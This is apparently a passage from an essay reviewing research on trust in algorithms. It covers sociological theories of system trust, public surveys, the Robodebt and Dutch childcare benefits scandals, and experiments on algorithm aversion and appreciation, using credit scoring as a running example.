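A credit score is embedded AI, so this evidence suggests that a loan officer's trust in it would start high and then fall. That pattern fits gradual learning but is hard to reconcile with a model in which trust always begins near zero. Under the updating rule above, an officer who expects the system to be right 60% of the time becomes more confident in it, one who expects perfection becomes less confident, and both end up expecting it to be right close to 90% of the time.

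### Distinct stages or gradual learning?

Longitudinal data have not shown that trust in AI passes through distinct stages, and the evidence is weak even for trust between people. Lewicki and Stevenson (1998) wrote questionnaire items for each of Lewicki and Bunker's three kinds of trust and asked people about different relationships. The items formed three groups. Identification-based trust was highest for the person respondents trusted most, and calculus-based trust was highest for professional contacts, but results for knowledge-based trust were inconsistent. McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi (2006) later found that calculus-based trust did not consistently appear as a separate kind across relationships. One of their studies followed people over time and found that trust developed and that the remaining kinds predicted different outcomes. This does not show that trust passes through stages,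 because people can have several kinds of trust without acquiring them in a fixed order.

Gradual learning fits the findings on AI better, though people do not all learn the same way. When researchers ask for a trust rating after every trial, some participants steadily adjust their trust to the system's performance, some remain distrustful throughout, and others give ratings that swing widely.

Gradual learning can also look like a series of stages. The cautious officer's estimate rises by 15 percentage points over the first ten cases. After the hundredth case, another ten cases with nine correct answers would raise it by only about a fifth of a percentage point. A researcher who surveyed officers often would see rapid change and then stability, even though the officers followed the same rule throughout.

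A change in what trust depends on would be better evidence for stages. For example, the vendor's reputation might strongly predict officers' trust in the first month, then stop predicting it once they knew the system. Lewicki and colleagues recommend measuring trust several times over a long period and adding diaries or interviews, because short laboratory experiments are unlikely to capture a change from calculation to identification. With a scoring system, researchers would also need a record of every update to tell whether the officer or the software had changed.

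## Do people trust the algorithm or the institutions behind it?

A loan officer can learn about a scoring system from thousands of scores. An applicant may encounter it only once, and learns only whether the loan was approved. Any trust the applicant has in the decision must therefore rest largely on something else, such as trust in the bank, trust in its regulator or a general belief that lenders are competent. Sociologists studied this kind of trust long before banks used machine learning, because people constantly depend on experts and organisations they cannot check for themselves.

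### Trust and confidence

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in *Trust and Power* (1979), treated trust as a way to reduce complexity. Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey explain in *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2022) that a person who trusts stops considering many of the alternatives open to them. A credit applicant could worry that the credit bureau has confused two customers, that the vendor didn't test its model on people like them, or that the bank installed it incorrectly. Trust lets the applicant set these worries aside and fill in the form, but it does not make the failures less likely.

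In a later essay, *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), Luhmann distinguished trust from confidence. People have confidence when they expect things to go well without considering alternatives. Most people out for a walk do not consider that a car might leave the road and hit them. People trust when they choose one action over others knowing that someone may let them down, as when they hire a babysitter. If things go wrong, people who had confidence blame something or someone else, while people who trusted partly regret their own choice.

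An applicant can be in either position, depending on how they see their situation. Someone who compares several lenders and picks one is trusting that lender, and may regret the choice after a refusal. Someone who believes that every lender uses the same bureau score sees no choice to make. Luhmann thought that people take part in large systems such as the economy mostly in this second way. They can complain about these systems but cannot leave them, and have "neither the need nor even the occasion to decide" whether to have confidence in them.

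Confidence can turn into trust if people gain a choice. Luhmann's example is elections, which to some extent turn confidence in politics into trust. A bank could give applicants a choice between the scoring system and a loan officer. Applicants who chose the scoring system and got a bad result might then blame themselves as well as the bank.

Luhmann also wrote about "system trust", such as people's trust in money. Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, explains that people can trust a system without understanding all of it, as long as they believe its controls work. It helps if they assume that everyone else trusts the system too. An applicant might never think about the scoring model but assume that a regulator would have stopped a bad one.

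Möllering contrasts this with the sociologist Susan Shapiro's 1987 point that the guardians of trust also have to be trusted. A regulator that relies on the bank's own tests is trusting the bank, and an inspector who checks the regulator would need checking in turn. Möllering answers that people have to stop checking at some point and accept the assurance they have.

### Shared expectations

The sociologist Lynne Zucker studied how trust developed in the American economy between 1840 and 1920. In her 1986 account, which Möllering summarises, trust has three sources: past dealings or reputation, social similarity such as a shared family background or ethnicity, and institutions such as professional associations, banking and legal regulation. Zucker argued that institutions became increasingly necessary over this period.

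A small-town banker might have lent to a family because the bank had dealt with them for years, or because they belonged to the banker's church. An online lender has neither reason, so it relies on a credit score to lend to strangers. The borrower in turn relies on the lender's licence and on consumer law.

Zucker thought institutions work mainly by giving both sides the same expectations, rather than by punishing cheating. People rarely notice these expectations until someone breaks them. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, on whose work she built, had people break the basic rules of everyday interaction, which confused and irritated those around them. A loan applicant might likewise accept a credit score based on past repayments without question, but protest if the lender also counted their friends' debts. So if applicants accept an ordinary score, that may show only that they regard scoring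 as normal, not that they have considered whether it is accurate.

Möllering adds that when an institution helps people trust each other, they have to trust the institution too. If applicants trust a lender because it has a licence, a scandal at the licensing body could damage their trust in every licensed lender, including those with excellent models.

### Where people meet the system

Anthony Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), used "expert systems" to mean bodies of technical or professional expertise that organise the world around us. (AI researchers use the same term for a type of computer program.) People who climb the stairs at home rely on the knowledge of architects and builders, though they could not check it. Giddens described this trust as faith in "the correctness of principles of which one is ignorant". It does not require believing that anyone has good intentions,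 so Ryan's objection that software has no goodwill does not apply. But an applicant can believe that credit scoring is technically sound and still doubt that the bank uses it in customers' interests.

Giddens thought Luhmann was wrong to limit trust to situations where people consciously consider alternatives. For Giddens, trust is a type of confidence and usually a continuous state. An applicant who has never thought about the scoring model could therefore trust it in Giddens's sense but not in Luhmann's.

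Giddens used the term "access points" for the places where people meet representatives of an expert system. Airline passengers, for example, meet the cabin crew, whose calm probably reassures them as much as any safety statistics. Experts also keep much of their work out of sight, and Giddens suggested that patients would trust medical staff less if they knew all the mistakes made on the wards.

In a bank, the access point is the loan officer or a call-centre worker, who probably did not build the model and may not understand it. Whether that person is courteous or rude could affect how credible a score seems, regardless of how good the score is. People who apply online may not speak to anyone until something goes wrong, so their access point is the complaints line.

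Giddens expected that after bad experiences at access points, some people would leave a system if they could, and others would become cynical and resigned. Nobody can opt out of all such systems. For example, people who dislike fluoridated water can drink bottled water, but very few would refuse piped water altogether.

### Judging the software and the organisation together

Lukyanenko and colleagues extended Luhmann's theory into the Foundational Trust Framework. They treat every person, program or organisation involved in trust as a system of connected parts. Some of a system's properties emerge only when its parts interact. Suppose a scoring model is usually accurate, loan officers are not allowed to override it, and the complaints team cannot see the data behind a score. Any one of these might do little harm, but together they leave an applicant with a wrong score almost no way to correct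 it, a problem that checking only the model's accuracy would not reveal.

The framework's proposed influences on trust include what the trustor knows about a system's parts, how predictable the system is, and which other systems it interacts with. The framework also proposes that trust can pass between systems, and that more passes between systems that are more alike. By this reasoning, an applicant who has had a bad experience with one bank's model may distrust another bank's model without having dealt with it.

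Lukyanenko and colleagues tell researchers what to measure but not what results to expect, because most of their propositions state that trust is "a function of" something without saying whether it raises or lowers trust. An applicant who learns that a lender shares data with an insurer knows more about how the lender interacts with other systems, but could trust the lender more or less for it.

Roger Mayer, who co-wrote the 1995 model, applied it to AI with the computer scientist Munindar Singh. Their paper, *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, argues that nobody can judge an AI system's trustworthiness apart from the organisation that uses it. The system's ability depends on how well it serves its purpose there. Its benevolence depends on how well the technology and the organisation together take people's interests into account, and its integrity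 depends on whether they respect social and legal norms. Benevolence and integrity are easier to apply to an AI system and its organisation together than to software alone.

Most loan applicants have no personal relationship with their bank, so Singh and Mayer define benevolence as care for the trustor and people like them. In their example, a mortgage system favours married applicants. A married couple who think this is unfair to single people could rate the system high on benevolence but low on integrity.

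Singh and Mayer's scorecard combines ability, benevolence and integrity with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which gives twelve groups of questions. One question is whether the AI looks for mitigating circumstances behind an applicant's credit lapses, and another is whether it gives truthful justifications for its decisions. Singh and Mayer suggest adding up the results, but a system that gave false reasons for its refusals would still score highly if it did well on everything else. In the 1995 model, a shortfall in one quality can be enough to undermine trust. Singh and Mayer do not test the scorecard on a real organisation.

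### What surveys show about AI and its makers

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Although 66% used AI regularly, only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, so at least 20% used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Only 43% thought current regulation was adequate.

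*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that confidence in AI developers and in regulation was the strongest predictor of trust in AI in its statistical model, with a coefficient of 0.62. This fits the view that people judge AI partly by the institutions behind it. But as in other one-off surveys, general enthusiasm for AI could have raised people's ratings of both confidence and trust.

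Confidence in the governance of AI also differs from general trust in institutions. Danes have high trust in public institutions, yet their average trust in AI was 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in Romania. Danes also rated the safeguards around AI lower, at 3.7 compared with 4.2. Between these two countries, trust in AI was higher where people rated the safeguards higher, rather than where they had more trust in public institutions.

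Trust also depends on who is using the AI. In both countries, people are more willing to trust schools and healthcare providers that use AI than commercial developers or government regulators. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) describes an earlier survey of 17,000 people in 17 countries, who had more confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations than in other bodies to govern AI. In August 2026, Euronews reported on surveys in Europe and North America that found distrust of both AI and the technology executives who promote it.

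*Conditional Values* (2026) argues that trust in AI's competence, in technology companies and in regulators are distinct, and that distrust of institutions can make AI more attractive. Someone who thinks officials are corrupt may see a machine as less corrupt. Similarly, loan applicants who believe that officers discriminate against them might prefer a scoring system. A single question about "trust in AI" cannot distinguish these applicants from people who like AI because they trust the bank.

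The wording of the questions matters too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in government by averaging three questions. One described governments as a part of AI systems and asked to what extent people trust them. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and to enforce the rules effectively. People who think a government has this power but will side with the companies could still score fairly high on trust.

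### Robodebt

Public inquiries can add detail to surveys of general trust by showing what happened when institutions failed. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. It compared the income people reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply other evidence, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the period of employment and calculate a debt.

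This arithmetic fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a person earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the second half. If the record shows employment for the whole year, the system averages the income to A$1,000 a fortnight and treats the person as having earned that much in every fortnight on benefits, when they earned nothing. The person then has to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

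In 2021, a Federal Court judge approved a settlement over the Robodebt scheme and put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal".

The commission found that trust was misplaced at several levels. Welfare recipients had reason to assume that a government debt notice had a legal basis. Cabinet approved the scheme after receiving a proposal that said it needed no new legislation, although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was unlawful without a change in the law. The public could assume that tribunals and the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, would catch unlawful debts. Some tribunal members ruled against the debts, but the rulings were not public, and the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. The commission also found that government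 departments had misled the Ombudsman.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance and could reclaim them later. For years it made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as failing to pay all of their own share of the costs. It wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, and tens of thousands of families suffered, some with debts of tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

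An algorithm was only one part of the affair. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of Dutch citizenship as a risk indicator was discriminatory. But much of the harm came from fraud investigations that officials had started themselves, and from the rule that a small error could cost a family the whole benefit, which a more accurate model would not have changed.

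The safeguards failed in different ways in the two countries.

| Presumed safeguard | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Officials went ahead despite legal advice | Officials and judges read the law as requiring full repayment |
| Courts and tribunals | Some tribunal rulings went against the debts but did not stop the scheme | The highest administrative court upheld full repayment until October 2019 |
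| Ombudsman | Departments misled the Ombudsman | The Ombudsman called for compensation in 2017, but most families waited years |
| Human staff | Automation removed checks that staff used to make | Staff checked applications but applied the same harsh rule |

Luhmann's view that people need only trust a system's controls is hard to apply here, because few recipients could have known that the controls were not working. Their trust in the safeguards was miscalibrated, like a loan officer's trust in a bad score. Shapiro's regress was a practical problem for Australian recipients, because the Ombudsman depended on information from the departments it was supposed to check.

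The effect on trust in government overall is less clear. People told the Australian commission that they had become afraid of the welfare agency or had lost faith in government. In the Netherlands, official surveys recorded a sharp fall in trust in parliament between 2020 and 2022. But trust had been unusually high early in the pandemic, and long, bitter coalition talks followed the 2021 election, so the benefits affair may not explain the whole fall.

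### Can trust in a system predict what people do?

Researchers who study individual decisions could object that trust in "the system" is too vague to predict anyone's behaviour. The Dutch election of March 2021 seems to support them, since the prime minister's party again won the most seats two months after the government resigned over the childcare benefits affair. In Musau's survey of American employees, trust in the organisation did not predict their intention to adopt AI. Luhmann did not expect a loss of confidence to change behaviour immediately either. He thought it would make people feel alienated, perhaps with no immediate effect on the system.

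Part of the problem may be how researchers ask about trust. Singh and Mayer cite a study in which Hamm, Smidt and Mayer asked people how willing they were to be vulnerable to the US federal government and whether it cared about people like them. The answers correlated more strongly with behaviour than a standard measure that political scientists had used for decades. So trust in a large institution can help predict behaviour if the questions are specific enough, though the study did not cover algorithms.

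*Trust in the face of uncertainty* argues that trust in a person concerns what that person may choose to do, while trust in an institution concerns its performance and reliability, and it advises researchers not to combine the two in one analysis. For example, a customer may like their loan officer but doubt the bank, and averaging the two ratings would hide both opinions.

Defenders of the systemic accounts can also reply that individual models leave out people who have no choice. The 1995 model assumes that people can decline a risk, but a welfare recipient who needs the money to live on cannot easily refuse to deal with the agency. Someone who paid a Robodebt demand may have believed it, feared debt collectors or lost the payslips that would have disproved it, so payment alone does not show trust.

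Luhmann's distinction suggests that the two groups should behave differently. People who stop trusting a system they can leave should withdraw, for example by borrowing from another lender or not borrowing at all. People who cannot leave should show their loss of confidence in other ways. They might complain more, leave official letters unopened or, if they can just about manage without the money, stop claiming benefits they are entitled to. Testing this would require comparing people whom a scheme had wrongly accused with similar people it had never contacted. The inquiries collected testimony from those who were harmed, but made no such comparison.

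## Do people trust algorithms less than human decision-makers?

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair gave people good reason to distrust automated decisions, but in the Dutch case officials did much of the harm. People who distrust a scoring system may distrust the human alternative just as much. Researchers therefore test whether people trust algorithms less by comparing how they respond to an algorithm and to a person doing the same job.

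Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Researchers also use both terms loosely for any preference between algorithms and people. Careful experiments have found both, largely because they differed in which person the algorithm was compared with, what the task was and what participants had to lose.

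### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, changed only the label on the advice people received. In their first experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some read that the advice was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average.

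Participants moved their answers further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The same happened when they forecast the chart positions of songs or predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date.

| Task | Participants | Weight on algorithm's advice | Weight on human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast song rankings | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
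| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the same man's weight, with one person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Experts on judgement did not expect this. Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers the materials for the attraction experiment and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would put 0.14 more weight on advice from a person than on advice from an algorithm.

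People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use too little of it. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant and the algorithm's from the guesses of 314 participants. The most accurate strategy would have been to give the person's advice a weight of 0.5, moving halfway towards it, and the algorithm's a weight of 1, adopting it fully. Participants gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they underused the algorithm's advice much more than the person's, even though they preferred it.

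In the recent paper *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues ran two preregistered studies, with analysis plans fixed in advance, to test whether mixing human and algorithmic advice reduces aversion to algorithms. They tried to produce aversion by showing participants that the algorithm was good but imperfect, a condition in which earlier work had found it. Participants instead gave the same advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced at least part of it.

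The word "algorithm" may have helped. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, gave 568 people advice on either stock prices or romantic attraction, under one of several labels. For both tasks, people followed the advice more when it was labelled as coming from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot". People might therefore respond differently to the same scores if a bank renamed its scoring system an "assistant".

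### Oneself, another person or an expert

The human in these experiments was an anonymous participant, and there was no special reason to think that person was right. Loan officers, by contrast, usually compare a score with their own judgement, and people tend to rate their own judgement more highly than a stranger's.

Logg and colleagues tested this difference by asking 403 people to estimate how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose in advance whose estimate would determine their bonus. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, while in the other, 66% chose it over themselves. The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, so the second figure was lower because people had more confidence in themselves than in another participant.

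People with professional experience may be harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public to make the weight estimate and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the EU by July 2017. The public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. But the two groups differed in many other ways (only three of the professionals were women, for example), so expertise may not have been the cause. In *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, a scenario study of 327 people, Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2024) found no significant link between familiarity with a task and trust in algorithms.

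A preference for a human expert over an algorithm is hard to interpret. A patient who follows a doctor's advice over a computer's may think highly of doctors without distrusting computers. Logg and colleagues add that there is no accepted standard for how much weight one expert's advice deserves, so it is unclear whether the patient is making a mistake.

What people know about an algorithm's accuracy also affects whether they trust it. Participants in the 2019 experiments had no record of the algorithm's performance. The best-known evidence of aversion, from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), came from people who had seen an algorithm make errors. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or were indifferent, though later papers cite the work as proof of a general aversion.

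Favourable information about an algorithm persuades only some people. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided when simply choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, but many did not. Mahmud and colleagues found that information about an algorithm's superior performance strengthened the link between familiarity with algorithms and trust, so people most familiar with algorithms may respond most to such information.

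### Does the task matter?

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, argued that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which seem to depend on opinion or intuition. In one of their field studies, they ran online advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm and counted how many people clicked.

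| Advice advertised | Clicks on human adviser | Clicks on algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Dating | 2.1% | 0.5% |

People clicked on the human dating adviser about four times as often as on the algorithm, but the difference for financial advice was small. They did not know they were in an experiment, which makes the result more realistic than most. But a click shows only curiosity about a service, and nobody had to follow any advice.

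People's reliance on an algorithm can depend as much on how its task is described as on what the task is. Castelo and colleagues asked people to rely on an algorithm's forecast of a stock index. They told some that prices depend on numerical indicators and others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance averaged 0.41 with the numerical description and 0.22 with the emotional one. When participants had also read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions, the gap almost disappeared, with averages of 0.40 and 0.36. A lender could presumably make its scoring system more acceptable by presenting lending as a matter of numbers, without improving the scores.

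The dating advertisements seem to contradict the attraction experiment, in which people gave an algorithm's advice more weight. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of the research, reports Castelo and colleagues' explanation that Logg and colleagues asked about decisions for other people, while studies that found aversion asked people to decide for themselves. A participant who wrongly predicts how a stranger would enjoy a dinner faces no consequences. The human alternative was also an adviser in the advertisements but the average opinion of 48 people in the experiment.

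Later work partly supports this account. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a research summary from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis that separated people who had to decide whether to accept a recommendation from people who only evaluated it. Deciders generally preferred human advice, but less so when the matter had little personal relevance. Evaluators showed no significant preference. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic choices. Participants showed little aversion by default, and the value they put on keeping control or getting a better outcome varied with the context.

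*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the largest attempt to reconcile the findings, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It explains people's preferences by whether they think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task needs personal treatment, rather than by how objective the task is. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they saw it as more capable and personal treatment as unnecessary. In all other cases, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

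In the 1995 model's terms, capability corresponds closely to ability, and the wish for personal treatment has something in common with benevolence. A loan applicant may accept that a model predicts defaults better than any loan officer and still want a person to consider why they missed two payments last year. According to the meta-analysis, the model's superior ability alone would not be enough to win that applicant over.

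Averages across all tasks conceal these differences. Like Li and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) found only a small average preference for humans. It pooled 440 effect sizes from consumer research, and the average preference was 0.21 standard deviations. Aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had fallen almost to zero in the most recent years. But the meta-analyses disagree about robots. In the consumer research, robots drew the most negative responses, while *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that appreciation was stronger for robots. The meta-analyses cover different sets of studies, so "AI" and "human" do not mean quite the same thing in each.

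### Conversations with chatbots

Most of these experiments used a single piece of advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people discuss a decision with an adviser. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with no one. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

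Participants rated the chatbot far more trustworthy than the human adviser, by 0.92 standard deviations, and also more rational and convincing. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Each average was uncertain by about £4 either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

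The ratings do not show that people trust advice more because it comes from AI. Logg and colleagues changed only the label, but here the advice itself differed. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers wrote 64.5. The chatbot also gave more facts and reasons, and it endorsed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Participants may have preferred an adviser that gave more detail and agreed with them more.

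The chatbot and the human advisers also gave similar advice. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for the humans, so even a large difference in trust could not have led to a large difference in donations.

Chatbots can even seem easier to approach than experts. *Tailored to you* (2026) measured how comfortable people felt seeking advice from different sources after a week of using a chatbot for advice. They were less comfortable asking friends (by 0.62 standard deviations) and subject-matter experts (by 0.66) than asking the chatbot, and even less comfortable asking acquaintances. Comfort is not the same as trust, since a person may prefer to ask software an embarrassing question even if they think a doctor would answer it better.

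### What a poll of executives can show

*Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026), published in October by the news site Axios, describes a survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company. Charter asked 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work whether they trust it more than their own judgement. The share who said they did was 32.8% among executives, 34.8% among managers and 16.3% among employees who manage nobody.

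The gap between the first two groups and the third is too large to be explained by chance. The figures do not show that executives differ from managers. The sample included only 503 executives, so even if Charter had sampled them at random, their percentage would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The survey left out everyone who does not use AI, so it cannot show that executives in general trust AI this much. Charter has also reported research by the economist Nick Bloom, which found that 28% of senior executives do not use AI at work and 69% use it for less than an hour a week, so the executives in the poll may be unusually keen on it.

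Answers to such a general question also cannot show whether the trust is sensible. An executive may have been thinking of a summary of a long report, while an employee may have been thinking of a problem with one customer's account. Peck notes that the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice on important decisions. It also compared AI with the respondent's own judgement, so it does not show whether executives would prefer advice from AI or from a colleague.

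A different question produced a very different percentage in a poll commissioned by the software company SAS. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that 66% of the 2,700 business decision-makers polled said they trust AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Respondents could say yes without ranking AI above themselves or anyone else.

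### When the decision is about you

People who are subject to a decision can't ignore it the way a loan officer can ignore advice. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Min Kyung Lee (2018) asked people to imagine four decisions at work, made either by an algorithm or by a manager. For assigning and scheduling work, which seemed to need mechanical skills, people rated the algorithm and the manager as equally fair and trustworthy. For hiring and evaluating performance, which seemed to need human skills, they rated the algorithm as less fair and less trustworthy, and it provoked more negative feelings.

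Participants' reasons concerned both ability and care. They considered algorithms efficient and objective, but doubted that software had the intuition to judge people. A good evaluation from a manager brought recognition, whereas some participants found evaluation by a machine dehumanising, an objection that would remain even if the algorithm were perfectly accurate.

In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven who had been the subject of AI-assisted decisions, mostly about jobs. Both groups said that trust depended heavily on the people around a system. The developers and managers talked about clients' trust in the team that built the system, and three stressed openness about how that team worked. None of the decision subjects mentioned this openness. One wanted employers at least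 to disclose that they were using AI, and another wanted to be able to negotiate with the system and point out what it had missed.

Adding a person to the process did not reassure everyone. One decision subject said, "I don't trust mixing humans and machines", because nobody could tell which had the final say. Fourteen interviewees are too few to show how common this view is, but the view is a problem for banks that expect applicants to feel safer because an officer reviews the score.

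People asked to imagine a court case trust human judges more than algorithmic ones, especially when the case is emotionally complex, even though they expect the algorithm to be cheaper and faster. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin studied court decisions in which AI only assists. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case decided this way. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, some an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest no explanation.

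With an explanation, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 after the first kind of explanation and to 4.33 after the second. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect, which is closer to benevolence than to ability.

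The headline of the press release is more positive than these figures. Even with an explanation, confidence in the process was barely above the midpoint of the scale, emotional trust was below it, and people leaned towards an appeal. The figures compare AI assistance with and without an explanation, so they do not show whether participants would have had more trust in a judge working alone. Fewer appeals would be a good result only if the decisions were right, because an explanation that makes a losing party feel respected could also discourage someone with a strong case from appealing.

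The decision went against everyone in the Dublin study, and people in that position may blame whoever or whatever made it. In a study of university students, opinions about how course topics were allocated depended strongly on whether the students had got a topic they wanted, but whether a person or an AI had made the allocation made no detectable difference. Researchers who survey only refused loan applicants could therefore mistake disappointment for algorithm aversion. To separate the two, they would have to compare approved and refused applicants, with some in each group believing that an algorithm had decided and others believing that a loan officer had.

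## What happens to trust after an algorithm makes a mistake?

In most experiments that found algorithm appreciation, people knew nothing about the algorithm's past errors. But loan officers learn about some errors when borrowers with good scores default. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people still choose an algorithm after seeing how it performs.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

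In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how successful each had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw how accurate their own forecasts of 15 students were, some saw the model's results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

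A later study with 1,036 people used the same design with a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* reanalysed the original data from both studies and reproduced the published results.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model (students) | Chose the model (airlines) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 54% |
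| Own forecasts only | 63% | 60% |
| Model's forecasts only | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

The model was the better forecaster in both tasks. In the student task, participants who saw both sets of results were off by 27 percentiles on average, compared with 23 for the model. In the airline task, they made almost twice as much error as the model. Seeing their own errors did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. Participants who had seen the model's results also avoided the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain this.

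Part of the loss of confidence was justified. In the airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was closer to the true number, 6. But 58% of participants who had seen both the model's results and their own made the mistake of betting on themselves, even though they estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks and the model's at 6.5.

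Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Their studies support this only indirectly, because participants did not see the algorithm and the person make identical mistakes.

### A little control

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people adjust a model's forecasts of students' results on a maths test. They told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

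In a second study, 47% of participants chose a model they could not adjust. The share was 71% when they could adjust the model's forecasts by 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 percentiles and 68% for 2. People seemed to want some control over the forecast but did not need much.

Participants in these two studies had read about the model's errors without seeing any, so the results do not show that control persuades people to return to a model after a bad experience. A third study came closer to testing this. Participants used the model for ten forecasts, with or without the power to adjust it, and then learned how far off those forecasts had been. For the next ten, more than 80% in every group used the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust it, 30% chose to rely on it completely, compared with 12% of the others. However, the others had made no forecasts of their own, so they had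 not seen how poor their own judgement was.

People like being able to adjust forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. When they could adjust a forecast by 5 percentiles, the share choosing another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing the algorithm's rose from 46% to 69%. A bank could use this preference by letting officers move a score by a few points, which would also keep their overrides small.

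Control may also explain why other experiments found no aversion. Schultze and Darrah, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, note that aversion is rare in studies where people revise their own estimate after getting advice. Darrah and colleagues found none even after showing people that the algorithm was imperfect. People in such studies can adjust their estimate towards the advice as much as they like, whereas those in the 2015 studies had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none.

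### How trust falls and recovers

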